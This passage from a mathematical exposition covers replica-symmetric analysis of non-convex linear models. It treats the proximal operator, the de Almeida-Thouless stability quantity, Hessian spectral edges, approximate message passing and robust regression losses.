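Take the linear model again, with inputs $x_i$ whose entries have variance $1/d$. The loss on an example is $\ell(v)$, a function of the prediction $v=x_i\cdot w$ for a fixed label, and primes are derivatives in $v$. The label depends on the input only through $x_i\cdot w_*$, where $w_*$ is the vector of true parameters, and on independent noise. The Hessian of the empirical risk, multiplied by $d$ so that its eigenvalues stay of order 1, is

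$$H=\frac1\alpha\sum_{i=1}^n \ell''(x_i\cdot w)\,x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I .$$

### Adding one example

Suppose we train the model on all examples but one, and let $g$ be its prediction on the one left out. Because training did not include this example, $g$ has the same Gaussian distribution as a prediction on fresh data.

Now add the example to the training set. Its loss pulls the prediction towards a better fit, and the other examples resist. Near the old minimum, $n$ times the risk is approximately quadratic with Hessian $\alpha H$, so the cheapest way to move the prediction from $g$ to $v$ costs $(v-g)^2/(2s)$, where

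$$s=x^\top(\alpha H)^{-1}x\approx\frac1n\operatorname{Tr}H^{-1}.$$

The new prediction minimises the sum of the two costs:

$$\operatorname{Prox}(g;s)=\arg\min_v\Big\{\ell(v)+\frac{(v-g)^2}{2s}\Big\}.$$

This function is the proximal operator of the loss. It takes the prediction on an example before training on it and returns the prediction afterwards. Setting the derivative to zero gives $v+s\,\ell'(v)=g$, so the prediction moves by $s$ per unit of slope in the loss. I call $s$ the response. It is large when the landscape is flat around the minimum. Differentiating once more gives

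$$\frac{dv}{dg}=\frac1{1+s\,\ell''(v)} .$$

For half the squared error, $\ell(v)=\frac12(y-v)^2$, the new prediction is $(g+sy)/(1+s)$, a weighted average of the old prediction $g$ and the label $y$. If a robust loss is flat for large errors, the prediction on an extreme outlier stays at $g$, so the outlier has no influence on the fit.

If the loss is not convex, let $-L$ be its most negative curvature. The expression in braces is strictly convex for $s<1/L$, so the new prediction is unique. For larger $s$ it may have two competing minima, and the prediction can jump from one to the other as $g$ changes.

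The response also determines how far apart replicas are. At a large inverse temperature $\beta$, the overlap of two replicas near the same minimum is smaller than $\|w\|^2/d$ by about $s/\beta$.

### The scalar equations

Three numbers describe the minimum: its overlap $m=w\cdot w_*/d$ with the true parameters, its squared norm $q=\|w\|^2/d$, and the response $s$. This $q$ agrees with the earlier one because, under replica symmetry, all zero-temperature replicas coincide, so their overlap equals the squared norm.

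Let $g_0=x\cdot w_*$ be the true signal for a random example. Then $g$ and $g_0$ are jointly Gaussian with variances $q$ and $\|w_*\|^2/d$ and covariance $m$. The label follows from $g_0$ and the noise, and $v=\operatorname{Prox}(g;s)$. In this notation, the equations of Montanari and Saeed are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v\,\ell'(v)\big]+\lambda q=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[g_0\,\ell'(v)\big]+\lambda m=0,$$
$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\ell''(v)}{1+s\,\ell''(v)}\Big]+\lambda=\frac1{\alpha s} .$$

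The two equations in the first line mean that the gradient of the risk has no component along $w$ or along $w_*$. The equation for $s$ follows from $\operatorname{Tr}(HH^{-1})=d$. Each example contributes $\frac1\alpha\ell''\,x^\top H^{-1}x$ to the trace. Because $H$ includes the example itself, $x^\top H^{-1}x$ is reduced from $\alpha s$ to $\alpha s/(1+s\ell'')$. Adding the ridge term $\lambda\operatorname{Tr}H^{-1}=\lambda ns$ and dividing by $ns$ gives the equation.

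For unregularised regression with additive noise and a loss that depends only on the prediction error, $m=\|w_*\|^2/d$. The only unknowns needed are then $s$ and the estimation error $e=\|w-w_*\|^2/d$, which satisfies $e=\alpha s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\ell'(v)^2]$.

These are the replica-symmetric equations of the model. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) proves that these equations exactly describe the global minimum under conditions that include $A<1$.

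### The AT quantity of a loss

Suppose that the prediction on an example before training on it changes slightly. Training on the example then cancels a fraction

$$c=1-\frac{dv}{dg}=\frac{s\,\ell''(v)}{1+s\,\ell''(v)}$$

of the change. For least squares, statisticians call $c$ the leverage of the example. The AT quantity is its mean square times the sampling ratio:

$$A=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{s\,\ell''(v)}{1+s\,\ell''(v)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

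The equation for $s$ fixes the mean of $c$ at $1/\alpha-\lambda s$. Without regularisation, therefore,

$$A=\frac1\alpha+\alpha\operatorname{Var}(c).$$

$A$ is large when there are too few examples per parameter, or when the examples differ greatly in how much they constrain the fit. For a given $\alpha$, least squares has the smallest possible $A$, because every example has the same curvature.

Convex losses always pass the test. Their curvature is never negative, so $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and $c^2\le c$. Therefore $A\le\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[c]=1-\alpha\lambda s$, and the inequality is strict because $c$ never reaches 1. Only negative curvature can raise $A$ above 1. An example with $s\ell''=-0.8$ has $c=-4$ and contributes 16 to the mean square, while an example with positive curvature contributes less than 1. For a smooth non-convex loss, $A$ grows without bound as $s$ approaches $1/L$,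 so it exceeds 1 before the proximal operator stops being unique.

If the proximal operator jumps, $A$ is infinite. Smoothing the jump over a width $\delta$ gives a slope of about $1/\delta$ for a fraction of about $\delta$ of the examples, which adds about $1/\delta$ to the mean square. The proximal operator of a loss that counts misclassified examples has such a jump. It moves a wrong prediction $g$ to the decision boundary if the penalty for the move, $g^2/(2s)$, is less than the loss of 1 that the move removes, and otherwise leaves the prediction at $g$. The replica-symmetric solution for the smallest number of errors is therefore unstable whenever $s$ is finite, which happens when no setting of the parameters fits every example.

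### The general form

Other regularisers need a second function, for the parameters. If each parameter has its own penalty $r(w_j)$, with $\sum_i\ell+\sum_j r$ as the total to minimise, one can add a single parameter to the model just as one adds a single example. The data exert a random force $b$ on it and supply a curvature $\eta=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\ell''/(1+s\ell'')]$. The two update functions are

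$$f_{\rm par}(b)=\arg\min_w\Big\{r(w)+\frac\eta2w^2-bw\Big\},\qquad f_{\rm ex}(g)=\frac{\operatorname{Prox}(g;s)-g}{s} .$$

The value of a parameter follows from the force on it through $f_{\rm par}$, and the force that an example exerts follows from its prediction through $f_{\rm ex}$. The condition of Vilucchio and colleagues then states that

$$A=\alpha\;\mathbb{E}\big[f_{\rm par}'(b)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[f_{\rm ex}'(g)^2\big]<1 .$$

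The product $A$ can be derived by following a disturbance around the loop, as for the spin-glass susceptibility. Suppose all predictions shift by small random amounts with mean square $\delta^2$. The mean square change in the forces from the examples is then $\mathbb{E}[f_{\rm ex}'^2]\,\delta^2$. Each parameter sums $n$ of these changes, each with a squared weight of about $1/d$, which gives a factor $\alpha$. The parameters' response multiplies the result by $\mathbb{E}[f_{\rm par}'^2]$. Each prediction then sums $d$ parameter changes, again with squared weights of about $1/d$, so the mean square shift in the predictions becomes $A\delta^2$. The disturbance dies out if $A<1$. In the SK model the spins interact directly, so there is only one function, $\tanh$, and its mean squared derivative times $\beta^2$ is the $\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\operatorname{sech}^4$ of de Almeida and Thouless.

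For ridge regularisation, $r(w)=\frac12\alpha\lambda w^2$ and $f_{\rm par}'$ is the constant $1/(\alpha\lambda+\eta)$, which equals $s$. The product then reduces to the formula above. The lasso, with a penalty proportional to $|w|$, sets many parameters exactly to zero. Those parameters do not respond to small forces, so they don't contribute to $A$, while the others have $f_{\rm par}'=1/\eta$. With squared error, this gives $A=k/n$, where $k$ is the number of nonzero parameters.

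Vilucchio and colleagues write $f_{\rm par}$ as a function of $b/\eta$, but the derivative must be with respect to $b$. Differentiating with respect to $b/\eta$ omits a factor of $1/\eta^2$. For least squares at $\alpha=4$, this mistake would give 2.25 instead of the correct 0.25.

The other concerns the proximal operator. Since $c=1-dv/dg$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\operatorname{Prox}'(g;s))^2\big]<\frac1\alpha .$$

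In one remark, Montanari and Saeed write the condition with $\operatorname{Prox}(g)-g$ in place of $\operatorname{Prox}'(g)-1$, though the criterion in their numerical work is correct. Without the derivative, the inequality can't be right because it depends on the units of the labels. In unregularised regression, the mean square of $\operatorname{Prox}(g)-g$ is $e/\alpha$, so the inequality would only require the estimation error $e$ to be below 1. With least squares, multiplying all labels by 10 multiplies this error by 100 but leaves the shape of the landscape unchanged.

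### The lower edge of the Hessian

$A$ also determines whether the Hessian bulk stays above zero. Define

$$G(s)=\frac1{\alpha s}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\ell''}{1+s\,\ell''}\Big],$$

where the distribution of the curvatures $\ell''$ at the minimum stays fixed while $s$ varies. The equation for the response is then $G(s)=\lambda$.

Start without a ridge term and subtract a number $z$ from every eigenvalue of $H$. This amounts to adding a ridge term of strength $-z$, so $s(z)=\frac1n\operatorname{Tr}(H-zI)^{-1}$ satisfies $G(s(z))=-z$. For very negative $z$, $s(z)$ is close to zero and $G$ is large. As $z$ increases towards the bulk, $s(z)$ increases and $G$ decreases. This can continue only until $G$ reaches its minimum, and for larger $z$ the solution can no longer follow. The lower edge of the bulk is therefore

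$$\lambda_{\rm edge}=-\min_sG(s),$$

where $s$ ranges over all positive values, or up to $1/L$ if the loss has negative curvature. A ridge term raises the edge by $\lambda$.

The slope of $G$ contains the AT quantity:

$$G'(s)=\frac{1}{\alpha s^2}\Big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{s\,\ell''}{1+s\,\ell''}\Big)^2\Big]-1\Big)=\frac{A-1}{\alpha s^2} .$$

For fixed curvatures, the mean square in this formula increases with $s$, so $G$ decreases to a single minimum and then increases. If $A<1$, the response lies on the decreasing branch, so the minimum of $G$ is below $\lambda$ and the edge is positive. At $A=1$, the response is at the minimum of $G$ and the edge is zero. Since $G$ is flat there, the edge shrinks like $(1-A)^2$, as it did for the spherical energies.

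The same calculation shows how sensitive the minimum is to random forces on its parameters. Differentiating $G(s(z))=-z$ gives

$$\frac1d\operatorname{Tr}H^{-2}=\frac{(\alpha s)^2}{1-A},$$

which has the same denominator as the spin-glass susceptibility.

All of this concerns only the bulk of the spectrum. Montanari and Saeed point out that their theory doesn't exclude eigenvalues below the edge, as long as their share of the total vanishes for large $d$. A single negative outlier would turn the supposed minimum into a saddle without changing $A$.

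### Least squares

With $\ell(v)=\frac12(y-v)^2$ and no regularisation, every curvature is 1 and

$$G(s)=\frac1{\alpha s}-\frac1{1+s}.$$

For $\alpha>1$, setting this to zero gives $s=1/(\alpha-1)$. Then $c=s/(1+s)=1/\alpha$, and

$$A=\alpha\cdot\frac1{\alpha^2}=\frac1\alpha .$$

The minimum of $G$ is at $s=1/(\sqrt\alpha-1)$, which puts the edge at

$$\lambda_{\rm edge}=\Big(1-\frac1{\sqrt\alpha}\Big)^2=\big(1-\sqrt A\big)^2 .$$

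This is the known lower edge for the covariance matrix of random data, the Marchenko-Pastur law.

| $\alpha$ | Response $s$ | $A$ | Lower edge | Training error ÷ held-out error, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.086 | 0.50 |
| 1.21 | 4.76 | 0.83 | 0.008 | 0.17 |

The last column is $1-1/\alpha$. Adding an example to the training set multiplies the error on that example by this factor. At $\alpha=1.21$ the model fits each label almost regardless of the other examples. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the estimation error is $\sigma^2/(\alpha-1)$, which rises from $0.33\sigma^2$ at $\alpha=4$ to $4.76\sigma^2$ at $\alpha=1.21$. The landscape has a single minimum throughout this range, but its lowest curvature falls by a factor of 30.

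A small ridge term is very effective near $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=1.21$, a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$ reduces the response to 1.82 and $A$ to 0.50, and raises the edge to 0.108.

Negative curvature has the opposite effect. Suppose that at a minimum with $\alpha=5$, 80% of the examples have curvature 1 and 20% have curvature $-\frac12$, with no ridge term. Then $G(s)=0$ has two solutions, $s=\frac12$ and $s=1$. At $s=\frac12$ the values of $c$ are $\frac13$ and $-\frac13$, so $A=\frac59$. At $s=1$ they are $\frac12$ and $-1$, so $A=2$. Only $s=\frac12$ is the actual response $\frac1n\operatorname{Tr}H^{-1}$. The other solution lies on the rising branch of $G$ and corresponds to no minimum, as we can tell from its value of $A$. The lower edge of the spectrum is at 0.031, compared with 0.306 for least squares at the same $\alpha$.

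With the same curvatures, there is no solution when $\alpha$ is below about 4.49. At $\alpha=4$ the bulk would extend to $-0.035$, so a point with these curvatures could not be a minimum. In a real model the curvatures depend on the solution, and the share of examples with negative curvature changes with $\alpha$.

### From the equations to a trained model

For a new loss, the expectations rarely have closed forms, and theorists solve the equations numerically. Montanari and Saeed do this for a robust regression loss by iterating

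$$e\leftarrow\alpha s^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell'(v)^2\big],\qquad s\leftarrow\Big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\ell''(v)}{1+s\,\ell''(v)}\Big]\Big)^{-1}$$

for up to 1,000 steps. They never let $s$ exceed $1/L$, and they compute the expectations by numerical integration. If the iteration converges, they evaluate $A$ at the result and call the solution stable if $A\le1$. They then run gradient descent on simulated data and compare its estimation error, its training loss and the lowest eigenvalues of its Hessian with the predictions.

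A non-convex loss can have several solutions, and $A$ alone doesn't determine which one is the global minimum. Vilucchio and colleagues identify it by writing the problem as a maximum over three scalars of a minimum over three others. The optimal value is the predicted minimum risk, and the solution to test is the one that attains it.

Once the equations are solved, computing $A$ requires only one more average over the same random variables. But it is easy to leave out, because the scalar equations produce definite numbers whether or not replica symmetry holds. Without $A$, the main evidence for replica symmetry is agreement with simulations.

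*Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) relies on such evidence for a more complicated model. The network receives a sequence of random vectors, called tokens, and must return the one that contains a hidden signal. Each of its several attention heads gives every token a weight, and the network averages the heads' outputs. The number of training sequences grows in proportion to the token length $D$. The overlap, norm and response become small matrices with an entry for each pair of heads, or for each head and hidden direction, and the proximal operator acts on all tokens and heads at once.

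In one version of the task, the signal combines a fixed direction with a second direction whose sign flips at random between sequences. With few sequences, both heads learn the same attention pattern and use only the fixed direction. Beyond a critical number of sequences, they specialise, one for each sign. When regularisation is weak, there is an intermediate phase where the heads differ only because they fit different chance patterns in the data.

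The loss is not convex, and Catteau and colleagues call replica symmetry a "heuristic technical assumption" in their derivation. To support it, they trained the model from random starting points with $D$ between 2,000 and 6,000, and found errors and overlaps that match the predicted global minimum. They add that the case of weak regularisation needs particular scrutiny, and that whether replica symmetry breaking is needed remains to be investigated.

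The agreement is good evidence that training reaches states very similar to the predicted ones. It is weaker evidence for $A<1$, because replica-symmetric averages can be accurate even when the solution is unstable. In the SK model at zero temperature, the replica-symmetric energy is within 5% of the true value although $A$ is infinite.

Catteau and colleagues also test the stability of their solutions and find the boundaries between phases by changing the scalar matrices slightly and iterating the equations. These changes affect all replicas alike, so they correspond to the longitudinal family in de Almeida and Thouless's calculation. The SK solution with $q>0$ passes this kind of test below the critical temperature, where $A$ is above 1.

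In the loop argument for such a model, a small random disturbance has a covariance matrix with one row and column per head. One pass from predictions to forces to weights and back maps this matrix linearly to a new one, and $A$ is the largest eigenvalue of the map. For two heads the covariance has three independent entries, so the replicon test reduces to finding the largest eigenvalue of a three-by-three matrix. A more direct check, by simulation, is to train twice on the same data from different starting points, match up the heads, and see whether the overlap between the two runs equals the squared norm of each. Under replica symmetry, two runs that reach the global minimum must agree in this way, up to symmetries of the loss.

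## Message passing and the proof of the replica-symmetric formula

The proof that the replica-symmetric equations are exact for non-convex linear models uses an algorithm called approximate message passing (AMP). AMP repeatedly multiplies a vector by the random matrix, subtracts a correction that depends on an earlier iterate, and applies a scalar function to every entry. Its progress can be predicted from a few scalars, and near a solution each step multiplies the squared distance between two runs by a factor $A$. The de Almeida-Thouless condition therefore also determines whether AMP converges.

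### The iteration for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model

In the SK model, AMP computes the average value $m_i$ of each spin. The field on spin $i$ suggests the equation $m_i=\tanh(h+\beta\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j)$, but this includes an effect of the spin on itself. Spin $i$ contributes $\beta J_{ij}m_i$ to the field on spin $j$, which changes $m_j$ by $1-m_j^2$ times that amount, and the change comes back to spin $i$ with another factor $\beta J_{ij}$. Each of these echoes is tiny, but they contain $J_{ij}^2$, so they all have the same sign and add up to $\beta^2(1-q)m_i$. In 1977 Thouless, Anderson and Richard Palmer subtracted this term, which gives the TAP equations:

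$$m_i=\tanh\Big(h+\beta\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j-\beta^2(1-q)\,m_i\Big).$$

Bolthausen (2012), in *An iterative construction of solutions of the TAP equations*, solves them for $h>0$ by iterating

$$m_i^{(k+1)}=\tanh\Big(h+\beta\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j^{(k)}-\beta^2(1-q)\,m_i^{(k-1)}\Big),$$

starting from $m^{(0)}=0$ and $m_i^{(1)}=\sqrt q$. The correction contains $m^{(k-1)}$ because an echo takes two steps to return.

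Now compare two runs that differ slightly, with a mean squared difference $D$ per spin. At the next step, the field on each spin differs by $\beta$ times a sum of $N$ small random terms, which has variance $\beta^2D$. (The correction removes the echoes, so the couplings act as if they were independent of the difference.) The function $\tanh$ multiplies the difference by its slope $\operatorname{sech}^2$. The new mean squared difference is therefore

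$$\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\operatorname{sech}^4\big(\beta\sqrt q\,Z+h\big)\,D=A\,D .$$

At $A=0.9$, fifty steps reduce the squared difference to about 0.5% of its initial value. At $A=0.99$ the same reduction takes about 520 steps.

Bolthausen proves this without assuming that the difference is small. For large $N$, every iterate from the first on has mean square $q$, and iterate $k$ has the same overlap $\rho_k$ with all later ones. These overlaps follow the recursion $\rho_{k+1}=\Gamma(\rho_k)$, where $\Gamma$ is the function from the global test of replica symmetry. Between 0 and $q$ this function is increasing and convex, with $\Gamma(q)=q$ and slope $A$ at $q$. Its slope is therefore at most $A$ everywhere on the interval, and

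$$q-\rho_{k+1}\le A\,(q-\rho_k).$$

The mean squared difference between successive iterates is $2(q-\rho_k)$, which shrinks exponentially for $A<1$. At $A=1$ the iteration still converges, but the difference decreases only like $1/k$. For $A>1$, $\Gamma$ has a second fixed point below $q$. The overlaps converge to that point, so the iterates keep changing by a fixed amount at every step.

When $A>1$, the averages can settle even if the individual $m_i$ do not. In *Propagating beliefs in spin glass models*, Kabashima had derived the same factor, without proof, for belief propagation, an algorithm that AMP approximates with far fewer variables. Kabashima ran belief propagation on systems of 1,000 spins at $T=0.5$, with couplings that favour agreement either strongly or weakly on average. In the weak case $A$ is about 1.36, as in zero field. The mean and the mean square of the $m_i$ quickly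 settled at their replica-symmetric values in both cases. When Kabashima instead iterated the TAP equations directly, with the current $m_i$ in the correction rather than the earlier one, even the averages failed to converge in the weak case.

Solving the TAP equations does not by itself prove that the $m_i$ are the true spin averages. Chen and Tang (2020), in *On convergence of the cavity and Bolthausen's TAP iterations*, proved that they are, provided that the overlap of two replicas concentrates around one value in a suitably uniform sense. Bolthausen also used the iteration to prove the RS formula for the free energy at high temperature, as *AMP algorithms and Stein's method* (2023) notes, and *The Replica Symmetric Formula for the SK Model Revisited* (2021) builds on the same construction.

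### State evolution

*The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (Bayati and Montanari, 2010) explains that AMP is easy to analyse if one imagines drawing a new random matrix at every step. The matrix is then independent of the current iterate, so each entry of their product is a sum of many small independent terms and is approximately Gaussian. Its variance depends only on the mean square of the iterate. Applying the scalar function to each entry gives the next iterate, whose mean square is a one-dimensional Gaussian integral. Repeating this gives a recursion for a few numbers, called state evolution.

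The real algorithm uses the same matrix at every iteration, which creates correlations that do not vanish even in infinite dimension. The correction in AMP cancels these correlations, so the algorithm behaves as if the matrix were new each time. Bayati and Montanari give the example of iterative soft thresholding, a popular method for recovering sparse signals that lacks the correction. In simulations, its behaviour is very different from the predictions of state evolution.

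Their proof uses a conditioning technique that Bolthausen developed for the SK model. After $k$ steps, the algorithm has used the matrix only through its products with the previous iterates. Given those products, the rest of the matrix is still Gaussian and independent of the past. The next product is therefore the sum of a new Gaussian part and a part determined by earlier iterates. The correction cancels the unwanted portion of this second part.

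The theorem applies to a fixed number of steps as the dimension goes to infinity. Bayati and Montanari proved it for Gaussian matrices and expected it to hold more widely. *Universality of approximate message passing under a fourth-moment tail condition* (2026) extends it to non-Gaussian matrices.

### AMP for a linear model

For a model trained on data, information passes from parameters to examples and back, so each step has two halves. Let $X$ be the matrix with rows $x_i$, and let $s$, $\eta$, $f_{\rm ex}$ and $f_{\rm par}$ be the response, curvature and update functions defined earlier, all at the solution of the scalar equations. One step of AMP is

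$$p^t=Xw^t-s\,u^{t-1},\qquad u^t=f_{\rm ex}(p^t),$$
$$b^t=X^\top u^t+\eta\,w^t,\qquad w^{t+1}=f_{\rm par}(b^t).$$

The entries of $Xw^t$ are the current predictions. The force $u_i^{t-1}$ from example $i$ has already moved the parameters, which changed the prediction for that example by $s\,u_i^{t-1}$. Subtracting that amount leaves the prediction the model would make if it had not trained on the example. The term $\eta w^t$ corrects the parameters in the same way. Its sign is positive because $f_{\rm ex}$ has a negative average slope.

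The corrections change the iterates but not the points to which they can converge. At a fixed point, $Xw=p+s\,f_{\rm ex}(p)=\operatorname{Prox}(p;s)$, so $u_i=-\ell'(x_i\cdot w)$. Substituting this into the second line cancels $\eta w$ and leaves the condition that the gradient of the training objective is zero. Every fixed point of AMP is therefore a critical point of the empirical risk.

Least squares without regularisation shows how much the corrections matter. Here $s=1/(\alpha-1)$ and $\eta=\alpha-1$. Let $e^t$ be the error of $w^t$, relative to the minimum, along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\mu$. Eliminating the other variables gives

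$$e^{t+1}=(1-\mu)\,e^t+\frac1\alpha\big(e^t-e^{t-1}\big).$$

The first term is gradient descent and the second is momentum. At $\alpha=4$ the eigenvalues of $H$ range from 0.25 to 2.25. Without momentum, the error along the steepest direction would grow by a factor of 1.25 at every step. With momentum, the error along every eigenvector oscillates with an amplitude that roughly halves at each step, so the squared amplitude shrinks by a factor of about 4, which agrees with $A=1/\alpha=0.25$.

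The earlier argument followed a small disturbance from predictions to forces to parameters and back. One step of AMP carries out this loop, so each step multiplies the squared distance between two nearby runs by $A$.

### The theorem for non-convex losses

Vilucchio and colleagues consider the same linear model with losses and regularisers that need not be convex. They prove that the minimum risk converges to the replica-symmetric value as $n$ and $d$ grow. If this value is differentiable under a small perturbation of the objective, the squared norm of any global minimiser and its overlap with $w_*$, which together determine the estimation error, also converge to their predicted values.

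The theorem's main assumptions are that the proximal operators have no jumps and that $A<1$ at the solution. The regulariser must also grow at least quadratically, unless the problem bounds the norm of $w$ directly. A technical assumption is that the labels are bounded. Taken literally, this excludes Gaussian noise, but the proof seems to need only a bound on the labels' average size.

The lower bound comes from an inequality that Yehoram Gordon proved for Gaussian processes. First treat the predictions $v$ as separate variables and enforce $v=Xw$ with a vector $a$ of multipliers. The minimum then becomes

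$$\min_{w,v}\,\max_a\Big\{a\cdot Xw-a\cdot v+\sum_i\ell(v_i)+\sum_jr(w_j)\Big\}.$$

Gordon's inequality replaces the Gaussian matrix by two independent Gaussian vectors $z$ and $z'$:

$$a\cdot Xw\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac1{\sqrt d}\Big(\|w\|\,z\cdot a+\|a\|\,z'\cdot w\Big).$$

The labels depend on $Xw_*$, so the proof applies this replacement only to the part of $w$ orthogonal to $w_*$. For every number $c$, the probability that the original minimum is below $c$ is at most twice the probability that the new minimum is below $c$.

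The new problem is much easier because, once the norms and overlaps are fixed, it separates into one-dimensional problems for the individual examples and parameters. This leaves an optimisation over six scalars, whose stationarity conditions are the replica-symmetric equations. One step exchanges a minimum and a maximum, which can only lower the value, so the result is still a lower bound.

This half of the proof uses neither convexity nor $A<1$, so even when the replica-symmetric value is wrong, it never exceeds the true minimum in the limit. The replica-symmetric value is also too low in the SK model, where it predicts a minimum of $-0.798$ per spin and the true value is $-0.763$.

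For convex losses, exchanging the minimum and maximum doesn't change the value, and a similar comparison gives a matching upper bound. Without convexity, Vilucchio and colleagues need another argument for the upper bound. The risk at any point is an upper bound on the minimum, so they use AMP to construct points whose risk approaches the lower bound.

They start the algorithm at a point that already has the predicted norm and overlap:

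$$w^0=\frac m\rho\,w_*+\sqrt{q-\frac{m^2}\rho}\;\zeta,\qquad \rho=\frac{\|w_*\|^2}{d},$$

where $\zeta$ is a standard Gaussian vector. State evolution then keeps the norm and overlap constant, but the individual parameters still move. The overlap between successive iterates passes through two increasing convex functions, one for the examples and one for the parameters. The product of their slopes at the end point is $A$, so the movement dies out exponentially when $A<1$.

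This convergence closes the gap between the bounds. The predictions at step $t$ are

$$Xw^t=\operatorname{Prox}(p^{t-1};s)+\big(p^t-p^{t-1}\big).$$

The replica-symmetric formula contains the average loss at $\operatorname{Prox}(p;s)$. The actual predictions differ from $\operatorname{Prox}(p;s)$ by the movement $p^t-p^{t-1}$, so their average loss approaches the formula's value as the movement vanishes. The risk of the AMP iterates then converges to the lower bound, and so does the minimum risk, which lies between the two. If $A>1$, the movement can persist. The norm, the overlap and the distribution of the parameters may all still be as predicted, but the algorithm no longer provides a point with the predicted training loss.

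In the mixed p-spin models, $A<1$ did not guarantee replica symmetry, because a better solution could involve overlaps larger than $q$. At zero temperature $q$ is the squared norm of the minimiser, so two minimisers with that norm cannot have an overlap larger than $q$. Here $A<1$ is therefore sufficient for replica symmetry, provided it holds at the solution that the six-scalar problem selects.

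### What the starting point leaves open

The algorithm's starting point contains $w_*$, the vector that training is supposed to find. This is legitimate in a proof that low-risk points exist, but nobody could run the algorithm this way on real data. The theorem therefore gives the value and some properties of the global minimum, but does not show that any practical method reaches it.

The theorem also allows local minima with higher risk, and the global minimiser need not be unique. Two global minimisers could have the same norm and the same overlap with $w_*$ and still be far apart. Montanari and Saeed's count of critical points addresses these possibilities for robust regression.

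A random start may also take too long for state evolution to apply. A starting point chosen independently of $w_*$ has an overlap with it near zero. If the labels do not depend on the sign of $x\cdot w_*$, state evolution predicts that the overlap will still be zero after any fixed number of steps. In a finite system, however, the overlap is only approximately zero and can grow. Chen and Shen (2025), in *Learning single index model with gradient descent*, note that gradient descent typically needs about $\log n$ steps to align with $w_*$ in such problems, which exceeds any fixed number as $n$ grows. They start instead from the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data, which lets them describe the path of gradient descent exactly. They can also describe its end point if the path soon enters a region with good curvature and stays there.

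The obstacle is thus the number of steps, not gradient descent itself. *State evolution beyond first-order methods I* (Celentano, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) treats gradient descent as one of a large class of methods that alternate between multiplying by $X$ and by its transpose. State evolution describes all of these methods for a fixed number of steps, although the recursion may have to track all earlier steps.

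Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, construct an AMP algorithm that starts from the data alone. Its first stage converges to a fixed point under a contraction condition, which for a model with one direction is $A\le1$. The algorithm must also reach the required overlap with $w_*$, and the best AMP method for estimating $w_*$ limits which overlaps are possible. This requirement is separate from stability, and the starting point of Vilucchio and colleagues satisfies it by construction. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, still describes the behaviour of AMP on non-convex problems as not well understood.

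### Robust losses and negative ridge penalties

Vilucchio and colleagues apply their theorem to regression with contaminated noise, in which a small fraction of the labels are outliers. They compare four losses, each a function of the prediction error $t$ with a scale $\xi$ where one applies:

| Loss | Behaviour for large errors | Lowest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | grows like $t^2$ | 1 |
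| Huber | grows linearly | 0 |
| Cauchy, $\frac{\xi^2}2\log(1+t^2/\xi^2)$ | grows logarithmically | $-1/8$ |
| Tukey, $\frac{\xi^2}6\big[1-(1-t^2/\xi^2)^3\big]$ for $\lvert t\rvert\le\xi$ | constant | $-4/5$ |

With the regularisation tuned for each loss, the non-convex losses have a lower estimation error than the convex ones, and Tukey's has the lowest. Simulations agree well with the predicted errors.

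The last column shows why Tukey's loss is the hardest for the theory to handle. Its proximal operator is guaranteed to have no jumps only if the response $s$ is below 1.25, compared with 8 for the Cauchy loss. At $s=1$, an example with the lowest possible curvature contributes 16 to the mean square in $A/\alpha$ under Tukey's loss, but only about 0.02 under the Cauchy loss. The advantage of Tukey's loss with outliers is therefore usable only if few examples fall where the loss curves downwards, or if there are enough data to keep $s$ small.

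The theorem also requires a loss that keeps growing, so Vilucchio and colleagues add a small cubic term to Tukey's loss for errors beyond $\xi$. They report that this makes a negligible difference in practice. Their evidence that Tukey's loss is optimal compared with Huber's is a numerical evaluation of the formulas for a particular noise model, although they call it a proof in their abstract. They acknowledge that tuning the parameters rigorously would require a stronger form of convergence than the theorem provides.

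Another application is a ridge penalty with negative $\lambda$, which rewards large parameters. For least squares, this lowers every eigenvalue of the Hessian by $|\lambda|$, and a minimum still exists as long as $|\lambda|<(1-1/\sqrt\alpha)^2$, which is 0.25 at $\alpha=4$.

The Huber loss behaves differently because it grows only linearly. Let $h(q)$ be the lowest average loss among all parameter vectors with $\|w\|^2/d=q$, so that the lowest risk at that norm is $h(q)+\frac\lambda2q$. For large $q$, $h$ grows at most like $\sqrt q$. If $\lambda<0$, the lowest risk therefore tends to $-\infty$ as $q$ grows, and there is no global minimum.

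It can still have a local one. The slope $h'(q)$ starts out negative or zero, rises to a positive maximum and then falls back towards zero. If $|\lambda|/2$ is below that maximum, the slope equals $|\lambda|/2$ at two norms. The smaller one is a local minimum of the risk profile and the larger one a local maximum. For stronger negative penalties both disappear, and the profile decreases all the way. (The appendix of the paper calls $h$ convex and gives the stationarity condition with the opposite sign, but neither fits this argument.)

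The theorem does not apply directly to a risk that is unbounded below, so Vilucchio and colleagues apply it separately at each fixed norm. The stability condition still has to be checked here, even though the loss is convex, because the earlier bound for convex losses, $A\le1-\alpha\lambda s$, guarantees $A<1$ only for positive $\lambda$.

They then ran gradient descent at $d=1000$ from starting points with different norms. Runs that started below the norm of the local maximum converged to the local minimum, and the others diverged. The profile correctly predicted which runs would converge in these experiments, but this is not guaranteed in general, because the profile describes the best direction at each norm and gradient descent may not follow that direction.

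## Robust regression: counting minima and running gradient descent

The theorem of Vilucchio and colleagues describes the lowest minimum of a non-convex training loss, but gradient descent may stop at a higher one. Montanari and Saeed count all the local minima. They apply the count to robust regression and compare it with runs of gradient descent. This comparison is probably the most direct test so far of whether the replicon condition predicts the outcome of training.

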